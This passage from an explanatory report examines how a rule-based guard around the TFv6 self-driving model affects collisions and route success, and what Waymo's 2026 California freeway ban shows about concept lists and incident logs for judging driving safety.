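The last four rows appear to refer to the unfamiliar routes, because the collisions are too frequent to fit the success rates on the familiar ones. If so, the guard cut pedestrian collisions from 19 to 9 in 300 runs. Chance could explain a good part of that drop, because the counts are small. The evidence for a higher success rate is stronger, although the figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard and not from a new run alongside the guarded version.

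The guard makes the car safer but causes delays. It can only slow the car or limit its steering, so the car more often drives too slowly or runs out of time. The driving score penalises both delays and collisions, which is why it hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome, which is the right approach for judging safety. On Bench2Drive, the guard lowered TFv6's success rate from 99.0% of routes to 94.8%.

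Nine pedestrian collisions occurred with a pedestrian rule in force, so the guard doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid pedestrians. It relies entirely on the perception system's output. When the perception system has low confidence that a light is red, the guard restricts the car less, so the rule is weakest when the light is hardest to see. The guard also can't plan. In one example, TFv6 steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car there because no acceptable command remained. The simulator recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but stopping in the oncoming lane would also be unsafe on a real road.

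Perfect perception wouldn't close the remaining gap by itself, because the planner must also respond correctly to what is on the road. The Fail2Drive leaderboard includes two systems that read the exact state of the simulator instead of using sensors. One, a version of the rule-based planner PDM-Lite, succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. The other, PlanT 2.0, succeeded on 58.0%, far less than TFv6 achieved with simulated cameras, lidar and radar.

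TFv6 also did far better than NS-Plan on Bench2Drive, with or without the guard. TFv6 uses lidar and radar as well as cameras and was trained differently, so this result is weak evidence about where rules should go. It does show that the quality of the underlying driver can matter more than the rules around it. Of the three approaches, the guard still provides the clearest guarantee, which is that no command will exceed a specified limit as long as perception is right.

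### How regulators and operators judge deployed cars

Regulators look at what a car does on the road. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents of this kind and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic.

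The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports. It stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway driving across the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). According to Potter, this was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

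None of these reports attributes an incident to a rule formula, and Waymo has not described its own checking layer as one. The incidents are still useful for testing a concept list. BDD-OIA's 21 concepts include neither a closed lane nor a police traffic break. If a barrier stands across the lane, a good network should predict *other*, and the repaired rules then stop the car. If there is a gap between the cones and the lane behind them is empty, every reason to stop may be false and *clear* true. The rules then permit *forward*, and the car could drive into the work zone while its prediction satisfies the formula.

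A low overall crash rate wouldn't contradict the DMV's finding, because it averages over all driving, most of it ordinary. The DMV acted on repeated failures in one kind of situation. The Highway Code experiment showed the same pattern on a small scale, with a high overall score and a complete failure at giving way.

A ban on freeways has a single condition, which a car can check from its map and position without recognising cones, signs or officers. Regulators can therefore make such a rule reliable, although it also rules out a great deal of harmless driving. Developers can use the same approach. If tests show that a car reads construction zones badly, the company can keep it off roads with planned works until its results improve, but this won't cover works that nobody has entered on the map.

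For a developer who does use a formula, its greatest value to a regulator may come after an incident. If the car stores its predicted concepts along with the video, an investigator can compare the two and find out what failed:

| What the record shows | What to fix |
|---|---|
| The closure was on the concept list, but the network missed it | training data or sensors |
| The list had no concept for a closure | the concept list, followed by new annotations |
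| The network reported the closure, but the formula permitted *forward* | the formula |
| The predictor ruled out *forward*, but the car drove on | the planner or the controls |

An end-to-end network without named concepts produces no such record, so its developers have to infer the cause from experiments. But the comparison is reliable only if the concepts match their names. If the model has learned a reasoning shortcut, the log may list a red light where there was a barrier, and the investigator has to work out what the model's "red light" concept represents before relying on it.

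Adding closed_lane to the reasons to stop takes minutes, and a program can check the new formula against every possible description almost as fast. Teaching the network to recognise closed lanes takes much longer, because the developer needs images of cones, barriers, arrow boards and flaggers, by day and at night. The developer then has to show that the car detects the closures it meets, since the new rule doesn't help with any it misses.
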